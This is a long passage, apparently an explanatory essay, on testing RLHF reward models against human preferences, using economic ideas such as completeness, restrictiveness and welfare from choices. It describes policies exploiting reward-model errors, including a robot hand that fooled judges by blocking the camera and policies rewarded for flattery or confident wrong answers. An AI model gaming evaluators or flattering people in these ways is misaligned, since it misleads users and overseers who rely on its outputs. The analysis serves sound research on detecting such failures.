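None of the sensitivity measures can show that a forecast will hold outside the data. An engineer might learn that a forecast depends on annotators' taste for longer responses and still not know whether that taste extends to padding. Bonhomme (2020) gave an example of misspecification in a comment on a later paper by Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro, about how informative descriptive statistics are for structural estimates. The three replied that they start from an extreme case in which, without further assumptions, any value of the quantity of interest would be consistent with any data. An engineer forecasting votes on responses unlike any in the training set is close to that position. The sensitivities then describe the consequences of the engineer's assumptions, and evidence for those assumptions must come from elsewhere.

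### How much of what is predictable does the model predict?

A model can be false and still capture nearly everything that anyone could predict. The economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues measure this with completeness, which they introduced in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019):

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The baseline is a naive rule such as guessing at random. The lowest achievable error is the error of the best possible rule using the same information. Suppose random guessing predicts 50 per cent of choices correctly and a reward model predicts 70 per cent. If annotators are so noisy that no rule could exceed 73 per cent, the model's completeness is 20/23, or 87 per cent. If they are consistent enough for the best possible rule to reach 95 per cent, the model's completeness is 20/45, or 44 per cent.

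Completeness depends on what information the rules may use. In the earlier pool, three quarters of annotators choose A over B 90 per cent of the time and the rest do so 10 per cent of the time. Always predicting A is right in 70 per cent of cases, which is the best any rule can do from the responses alone, so its completeness is 100 per cent. A rule that also knew which group each annotator belonged to would be right 90 per cent of the time. Measured against that rule, always predicting A has a completeness of only 50 per cent. Developers who report high completeness should therefore say what information they allowed the rules to use.

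The usual formula scores a model by its best-fitting version. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes an alternative, probabilistic completeness, which accounts for all of a theory's predictions and the weight it puts on each. For a reward model, engineers could average the error over several training runs. A training recipe that occasionally produced an excellent model but usually a poor one would then score badly.

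High completeness is less impressive if the model could have fitted anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), by Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang, therefore pairs it with restrictiveness. The analyst generates many artificial datasets, fits the model to each, and calculates the average share of the baseline's error that remains after fitting. A share near zero means the model can fit almost any pattern.

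For the Bradley-Terry model, we can work this out. Suppose annotators compare every pair among n responses, and we draw the log-odds for each pair independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs but only n − 1 reward gaps to fit them with. If the baseline predicts an even split and we measure squared error in the log-odds, the average share left over is

1 − (n − 1) / [n(n − 1)/2] = 1 − 2/n

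With two responses, some reward gap always fits the votes, so they can't test a Bradley-Terry model. If every pair is compared, a third of the comparisons among three responses are left to test the model after its rewards are fitted, and with 20 responses the share is 90 per cent. Fitting the votes on 20 responses well is therefore a hard test, but fitting a collection of unconnected pairs doesn't test the model at all.

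An older measure by Reinhard Selten is the fraction of possible datasets that a model can explain perfectly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) objects that two models can each allow half of all possible patterns, and so get the same score, even though only one of them describes a clear regularity. It also notes that machine learning methods tend to achieve high completeness, and completeness and restrictiveness seem to trade off. Engineers could test how restrictive a reward model is by training the same network on invented preferences. If it fitted those as well as real ones, its fit to the training data would not be evidence for its assumptions, although its accuracy on new data still could be.

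### Moving between settings

A flexible model may do well in one setting by learning patterns that hold only there. Economists have started to measure transfer between settings separately, for example in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022). One simple measure compares a model trained elsewhere with one trained in the new setting. Suppose a reward model trained on general conversations has an average penalty per comparison of 0.64 on medical questions. Giving each answer a 50 per cent chance would score 0.693, and the same kind of model trained on medical comparisons scores 0.60. The first model achieves (0.693 − 0.64)/(0.693 − 0.60), or 57 per cent, of the second model's improvement over even odds.

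With data from ten settings, engineers could hold out each in turn and look at the worst results as well as the average. A model that scored 57 per cent in all ten might be safer to use in an eleventh than one whose scores ranged from 90 per cent to below zero. But the ten settings would need to resemble those where the model will be used later, and a newly trained policy may resemble none of them.

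### Should analysts rely on models at all?

Economists disagree about how far to trust any of this. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke wrote in 2010 that a "credibility revolution" had taken place, as researchers came to rely on experiments and on events that resemble them. A well-run randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate of a programme's average effect with very few assumptions. Structural models need many assumptions, and Todd and Wolpin, who defend these models, concede that economists usually choose functional forms and error distributions partly to make computation easier. They also concede that economists may disagree about the right theory of behaviour, and call validating and choosing between models perhaps the most vexing problem in empirical research.

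They reply that experiments answer too few questions. Trials are expensive, so most test one version of a programme, and economists can learn little from the results about what a different version would do or cost. Rawat and Rust compare a structural model to a crash test because economists can use it to try out a reform on a computer before imposing it on anyone. Michael Keane answered the critics by testing such models on nonrandom holdouts, as he did with Wolpin in their study of welfare benefits.

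The record does not settle the matter for either side. LaLonde's results counted against non-experimental methods. In the 1970s the United States also ran a series of experiments with a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a threshold. Gary Burtless (1987) compared the results with non-experimental estimates, which showed working hours responding somewhat more strongly to taxes. Todd and Wolpin add that the experiments had design problems, so one could not presume that the experimental figures were better.

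Engineers training with reward models have less choice about relying on a model than evaluators of government programmes do, because training needs a score for every response the policy writes and nobody can run an experiment on each one. Randomised votes on the finished policy remain informative even if the Bradley-Terry model is badly wrong, so engineers can use them to check the result at intervals. But to predict what a different penalty or another month of training would do, they have to trust a model again.

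### From errors in the reward to regret

The sensitivity of a decision to an imperfect reward is also a mathematical question, and computer scientists have proved some answers. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, compare a policy's average learned reward with its average true reward, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that

difference ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training distribution)

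where C measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those used to train the reward model. To compute C, take the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, square it, average over the old distribution and take the square root. A policy that has not changed has a C of 1.

Suppose ordinary responses have a true reward of 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in 1,000 is worthless, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 1. The mean squared error is 0.001, and the model misorders only about one pair in 500. Training then raises the share of worthless responses to a half. C² is now 0.5²/0.001 + 0.5²/0.999, or about 250, so C is about 15.8. Multiplying C by the root mean squared error of 0.032 gives a bound of about 0.5. The actual gap between the average score and the average true reward is also 0.5, because the average score is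 0.75 and the average true reward has fallen to 0.25. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point is 2.8, about the same as for best-of-42 sampling.

The bound also limits regret. If training finds the policy with the highest learned reward, after any penalty, that policy's regret is at most the reward model's overestimate of it plus the model's underestimate of the truly best policy. Regret is therefore at most the sum of the two policies' C values, multiplied by the square root of the training error. A small enough training error guarantees low regret, but how small it must be depends on which policies training might produce. C can be enormous for a policy that writes responses the old policy almost never wrote, and the guarantee is then useless.

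Fresh comparisons reduce C directly. If half the training responses in the example came from the new policy, C would fall from 15.8 to 1.15. The same reward model would then have a mean squared error of 0.25, so its fault would be easy to detect.

If a reward model cannot represent the true reward, more data from the same distribution will not fix it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a misspecified reward model can lead to the wrong policy even with unlimited data and unlimited training. Suppose the quality of a response is L − L²/4, where L is its length in hundreds of words, so that quality rises up to 200 words and then falls. An engineer fits a straight line to responses whose lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 200 words. The best line rises by 0.5 per hundred words, however many responses the engineer collects.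 A policy that followed this line and wrote 600-word responses would have a quality of −3, compared with 1 at the peak. For responses of 400 to 600 words, the best line instead falls by 1.5 per hundred words, so the best approximation depends on which responses the policy produces.

### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

Errors can also enter through the assumed link between rewards and choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which of these errors are harmless when there is unlimited data. An analyst who assumes the logit formula will still identify the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Ranking all policies correctly is much harder, because the person must follow the logit formula exactly and the analyst can be wrong only about the noise scale.

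Suppose three replies have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a person chooses them 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. The analyst correctly ranks the first reply on top but puts the third above the second. Best-of-N sampling would then pick the third reply over the second whenever the first was missing from the sample. Both results also assume that some reward reproduces the observed choices exactly. The votes on the misspelt reply violated that assumption, which is why a Bradley-Terry model could rank the wrong reply first.

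In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate study how far a misspecified choice model can move the inferred reward from the true one, using a version of the STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1. They prove that for any continuous model of choice, including the logit, an arbitrarily small error in the choice probabilities can lead to a distance close to 1. This can happen when rewards are nearly flat. Under the logit, a person who prefers A to B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time, and a person who prefers B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75 per cent of the time, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference.

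This example is a worst case. STARC measures loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and here that gap is tiny, so even the worst policy loses little reward in absolute terms. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible reward, but it doesn't show that typical errors are large.

The paper's results on planning are more troubling for AI agents that work through long tasks. An analyst who assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor can infer a reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. This happens because of potential-based shaping. With an assumed discount factor of 0.9, a reward that gives 9,000 points for entering the city centre and subtracts 10,000 for leaving on the next step fits a driver's routes as well as a reward without those two terms. If the true factor is 0.899, the penalty is worth only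 8,990 points on entry, so every trip through the centre adds a spurious 10 points. Small errors about where actions lead can do similar harm.

Skalse and Abate suggest that analysts might avoid these failures by restricting the reward functions they consider, for example by excluding those with huge rewards that nearly cancel, provided the true reward function is not excluded. This particular problem does not arise when annotators compare complete responses to a single prompt, because there are no later steps to discount.

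## Does passing these tests show that the intended preferences were captured?

A reward model could pass every test described so far and still not capture the preferences its designers intended. Annotators' choices depend partly on what they value, and partly on their mistakes, haste and limited knowledge, and on the wording of the rating instructions. To predict those choices perfectly, a model has to reproduce the effects of all these influences, but designers want only some of them in the reward.

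Baseball is a simple case because the intended standard is written down. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone that umpires call is closer to an oval, shorter and wider than the official one. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical robot umpire trained on those calls. The robot would learn the oval and would be very accurate when tested on the umpires' later calls. More training data would only make it match the oval more closely. The designers could discover the error by checking the rule book, but they couldn't do the same for a quality like tact, which has no written standard.

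*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives several reasons to expect such gaps in preference data. Developers often pay annotators per example, which gives annotators a reason to cut corners. Annotators looking for text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers. Developers also choose the instructions, and in 2023 Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the wording of instructions affects the results. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's annotators partly for their agreement with its researchers. That probably brought the annotators' choices closer to the designers' intentions, but it made the annotators less representative of users.

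### When the same kind of judge trains and evaluates

When people judge a policy trained on a reward model, human approval is used for both training and evaluation. Casper and colleagues object that failures in one are therefore correlated with failures in the other. In one of their examples, people judged a robot hand from flat images as it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, because annotators could not distinguish this from reaching for the object. Judges who saw the same images would also have approved of the finished policy, but a second camera angle would have revealed the error.

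Correlated failures can reverse the result of an evaluation. Suppose a trained policy wins 60 per cent of votes against its starting point when voters notice no serious error in its answer, and no votes when they notice one. 30 per cent of its answers contain a serious error, but voters notice only 20 per cent of these. The policy then wins 0.6 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.2), or 56 per cent of the votes, and looks like an improvement. If voters noticed every serious error, it would win only 42 per cent.

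If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, random holdouts, forecasts for new annotators and votes on a trained policy all share this weakness with the J test. The same weakness may also explain why the GPT-4o update did well in its user trial.

### Differences that are hard to see

When annotators split evenly between two responses, a reward model learns to score them about equally. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can have two causes. The responses may really be close in value, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to notice, as when its rival is fluent but subtly misleading. Xing models the choice as

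log-odds of choosing A over B = η + βΔ

where Δ is how much better A would seem to someone who had considered everything relevant, β is how much attention the annotator pays to that difference, and η is a default, such as a habit of favouring confident answers.

Suppose A is accurate and B is confidently wrong. Δ is 2, but B's confident tone biases annotators towards it, so η is −1. A hurried annotator with a β of 0.25 has log-odds of −0.5 and chooses A 38 per cent of the time. A careful one with a β of 1 has log-odds of 1 and chooses A 73 per cent of the time.

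Choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. Xing proves that if the defaults can take any value, any reward is compatible with the data. A specification test may not help either. If annotators pay equal attention to every pair, and confidence adds a fixed amount to a response's appeal, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. The fitted reward is then β times the true reward, plus the bonus for confidence. With hurried annotators, this reward model would pass the test and still score the wrong answer higher.

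Uneven attention causes a different failure. In a numerical version of Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. Annotators choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent and B over C 88 per cent, so the majority is right about every pair. But the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B ranks first because its advantage over C is very easy to see, much as the corrected warm reply ranked first in the spelling example. In this case, the test on three responses would detect the problem if there were enough votes.

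An improvement can also lose most comparisons if most annotators overlook it, however valuable it is. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of response. Annotators always recognise the first kind as worth 1. They recognise the second as worth 10 in 40 per cent of cases and otherwise judge it worthless. The second kind loses 60 per cent of its comparisons with the first, although its average rating would be 4.

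Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, the cyclic share averaged 2.5 per cent, and it reached 4.2 per cent in fewer than one simulation in 100. Like Makur and Singh's chatbot tests, this result is evidence against giving each language model a single score. It is weaker evidence of uneven attention, because pooling different prompts and voters could produce the same pattern. The result was also no longer statistically significant when Xing counted ties as half a win.

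Response times might help engineers tell a close pair from one with a hidden difference. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was nearer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but response time was informative, falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Response times in preference annotation may be harder to interpret, because someone who never notices a misleading step could answer just as quickly as someone with an easy choice.

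### The case for predicting choices

Designers could reply that they need only predict people's choices, not identify what lies behind them. Many decisions require only a good forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts a policymaker considering a rain dance, who needs to know whether dancing causes rain, with one deciding whether to take an umbrella, who needs to know only whether rain is likely. Similarly, an engineer who wants to show users the reply they would pick can do so without knowing why they would pick it.

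There is also a principled argument that a reward model only needs to predict choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest that choices can guide judgements about welfare simply because they are choices, whether or not they reflect an underlying objective. Utility is then a tool for predicting unobserved choices. On this view, a reward model that predicts all of them needs to do nothing more, and designers are not entitled to overrule people by appealing to what they really want.

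However, choices can conflict. For example, an annotator might pick a flattering reply after ten seconds and a candid one after ten minutes. Bernheim and Rangel use the term "ancillary conditions" for features of a choice, such as its timing or the order of the options, that can affect behaviour but that the analyst considers irrelevant to welfare. They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if the person never picks y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. They prove that this relation has no cycles, so any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option is unambiguously chosen over.

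Suppose the annotator also sees a rude reply and never picks it, with or without a time limit. Both other replies are clearly preferred to the rude one, but the annotator's choices do not establish whether the candid reply ranks above the flattering one. A reward model that favours flattery might predict the ten-second choices perfectly, but the ten-minute choices would support the opposite ranking equally well.

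Analysts can resolve such conflicts by excluding some choices, but they need a better reason than disliking the result. Bernheim and Rangel exclude a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes injured because they look only to the left before stepping into the road. No one infers that they wanted to be hit, because they choose differently when they notice the traffic. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that a person makes under suspect conditions but contradicts under sound ones. By this definition, an annotator who overlooks a false claim may have made a mistake, but one who fully understands both replies and still prefers flattery has not.

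This approach needs changes before it can apply to reward models. Noisy annotators will occasionally pick almost anything, so engineers would have to replace "never" with a weaker requirement, such as a majority favouring the same response under every condition. The approach also concerns the welfare of the person choosing, while annotators usually judge replies to somebody else.

### The case for a theory of choice

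Economists who build structural models want to make stronger claims about welfare. Rawat and Rust count the ability to make such claims among the main advantages of these models. An analyst who has recovered people's preferences can estimate whether a new programme would make them better off, which an analyst with a reduced-form model cannot do. But the estimate is only as reliable as the model's account of how people choose.

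Kleinberg et al. illustrate what can go wrong without such an account. A "smart" pantry tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner likes crisps too much and has been buying only small bags to limit how many they eat. The crisps always disappear quickly, so the pantry orders larger and larger bags. Its forecasts of what the owner will eat are correct, but the owner ends up eating far more crisps than they want to.

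Kleinberg et al. describe an audit of Facebook that found something similar. The algorithm that ranks friends' posts placed posts lower when the friend was of a different race from the user in the United States, or of a different religion in India, even after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content. Yet users seemed to value both groups' posts equally when asked directly. The algorithm that suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that the ranking algorithm had learned from clicks that users made automatically and would not endorse on reflection.

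But choices cannot confirm the theory used to interpret them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even an analyst who favours simple explanations cannot use behaviour to rule out the absurd theory that people consistently choose what they like least. Evidence about people's errors has to come from something other than their choices, and Kleinberg et al. concede that psychology more often supplies the direction of a bias than its size.

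A partial theory of annotator behavior can still be useful. Researchers used eye-tracking to measure how much a search result's position near the top of the page increases clicks, and search engines improved when their designers corrected for this effect. Engineers could similarly correct for the effect of response order on annotators' choices without explaining the rest of their behavior.

The case for a theory of choice is strongest when training is intense, because training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly. For example, hurried and careful annotators might make the same choices on nearly all of the starting policy's responses, but a policy trained on the hurried annotators' choices will tend to produce more of the responses on which the two groups disagree.

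### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption both arguments share. They propose that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good assistant might decline to flatter someone who wants flattery, just as a good doctor might decline to prescribe what a patient requests.

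Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators rarely report their own preferences, so much of what engineers describe as learning preferences already works as training to a standard. Developers ask annotators how well a response follows instructions, or whether it is helpful and harmless. An annotator can judge that a response answers a question about fishing well without being interested in fishing.

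They also doubt that preferences are stable or complete enough to serve as a target. People's preferences adapt to what is available, sometimes in oppressive or addictive surroundings. People may also be unable to trade off two values, in which case no single number represents what they want. Asking what someone would prefer with better information solves only part of the problem, because even well-informed people's preferences change, and it is unclear whether the earlier or later ones should count.

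Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think reward models can be useful for narrow tasks. Someone who wants help with mathematics homework can usually say how much brevity to give up for correctness, and a single score can represent that trade-off. But they do not expect a reward model learned in one context to represent what a person wants across many.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal would change how engineers test a reward model. If new rating instructions reverse annotators' choices, an analyst who relies on choices alone would see a nuisance, but on this proposal the annotators may now be applying a different standard. Engineers would have to state the standard, check whether annotators apply it consistently, and then check whether the reward model's scores match their judgments. Annotators can still be hasty or misled when they apply a standard, and people may disagree about how candid a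 good assistant should be, so engineers would still need evidence about annotators' errors.

### One reward for two groups

Even error-free choices can lead to a reward that fits nobody. Suppose half of the annotators like warmth and half like bluntness, and each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly:

| Reply | Reward for those who like warmth | Reward for those who like bluntness | Reward fitted to everyone |
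|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Blunt | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first group chooses the mixed reply over the warm one 27 per cent of the time and the second group does so 88 per cent of the time, for an average of 57.5 per cent. Across the two groups, the mixed reply beats the blunt one by the same margin, and the warm and blunt replies tie. The fitted reward reproduces all three shares exactly, so the test on three responses finds no misfit. But that reward ranks the mixed reply first and the other two equal, even though nobody likes the mixed reply best or is indifferent between the other two.

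If the starting policy wrote the three replies equally often and the penalty weight were 1, a policy trained on the fitted reward would write the mixed reply 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 30 per cent. A policy trained on one group's reward would write that group's favourite 71 per cent of the time. Real annotators often disagree, and standard reward models treat their disagreement as noise. Casper and colleagues cite three studies in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63 and 77 per cent of the time.

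Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, shows that majority preferences can be impossible to represent with scores. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and no scores can put each response above the one it beats. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model would score all three responses equally.

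A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other in a majority vote. When one exists, standard reward modelling can still fail to rank it first, because the method ranks responses by their average share of the votes, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed. In Xing's example, A is the Condorcet winner but B gets the highest score.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that this cannot happen if exactly one annotator has judged each pair. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice, where pairs often get only one judgement because a second would double the cost. But one person's choice then counts as the majority for each pair. If 52 per cent of people prefer A to B, a randomly chosen annotator will favour B 48 per cent of the time. The theorem guarantees only that the reward model finds the winner according to the recorded choices.

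For data with several judgements per pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing the votes on each pair with one label for the majority's choice. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule), so it always puts a Condorcet winner first. It would correctly rank A first in Xing's example. But it would treat a vote of 51 to 49 the same as one of 99 to 1, and so lose evidence about the size of reward gaps, which reinforcement learning uses.

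Neither rule determines what designers should aim for when people disagree. Designers might choose the majority's favourite reply, a compromise, or a different reply for each user, and the votes are compatible with all three.

### Evidence from outside the original choices

To find out whether a reward model has captured their intentions, designers need evidence that is unlikely to contain the annotators' errors. They could have specialists check sources and judge a few hundred pairs slowly. This assumes that the specialists share the designers' aims and that time and expertise remove the errors that matter, and neither assumption is certain to hold. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Kleinberg et al. describe one in which many radiologists failed to notice a gorilla that researchers had added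 to an X-ray.

Engineers can learn more by assigning time limits at random. In Xing's formula, if extra time raises attention from β₁ to β₂ and leaves the default unchanged, the log-odds change by (β₂ − β₁)Δ. In the example of the confident wrong answer, the log-odds rise from −0.5 to 1. This increase shows that A is the better answer, even if neither value of β is known. The conclusion would not follow if extra time also changed the default, for instance by giving a confident tone longer to persuade.

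Designers could instead tell annotators about a false claim they missed and ask them to choose again. This assumes that the correction is accurate and that annotators respond to its content instead of guessing which answer the designers want. A comparison group could receive an equally long correction of an irrelevant detail. The second choice deserves more weight only because the annotator now knows a relevant fact. Coming later is not enough, because, as Bernheim and Rangel argue, asking people to choose between their earlier choices only produces another choice, and this could be repeated indefinitely.

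Later regret would give designers evidence about a reply's consequences. They could ask the nervous presenter, a week after the talk, which reply they wish they had received. The presenter would have to know how the reply affected the talk, which is hard to judge because a talk can go badly even after good advice. Designers would also have to assume that the later judgement should count for more than the original choice. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people trust a choice made at a distance because it is free of temptation, while others trust the choice made in the moment because only then does the person fully appreciate the reward. Choices alone cannot settle this disagreement. Designers could instead ask people how satisfied they are, but Bernheim argues that direct measures of well-being have serious conceptual problems of their own.

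Tasks with known answers avoid most of these problems, but they cover only what someone can check. Engineers can also use them to test the judges. In the earlier voting example, they could use such tasks to find that voters notice only a fifth of serious errors, and then estimate that the policy's true win rate was 42 per cent instead of 56. This assumes that voters notice the same share of errors on other questions. They may well notice fewer on questions so difficult that nobody knows the answer.

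All of this evidence costs more to collect than ordinary comparisons, so Kleinberg et al. recommend collecting it for a small sample and using that sample to correct the larger dataset. Suppose flattery raises the log-odds of a quick choice by 0.9 but lowers those of a careful choice by 0.2. If both kinds of choice have the same noise scale, engineers could subtract 1.1 from the score of every flattering response. They would need to repeat the careful review after training, because the new policy might have learned other ways to please hurried annotators.
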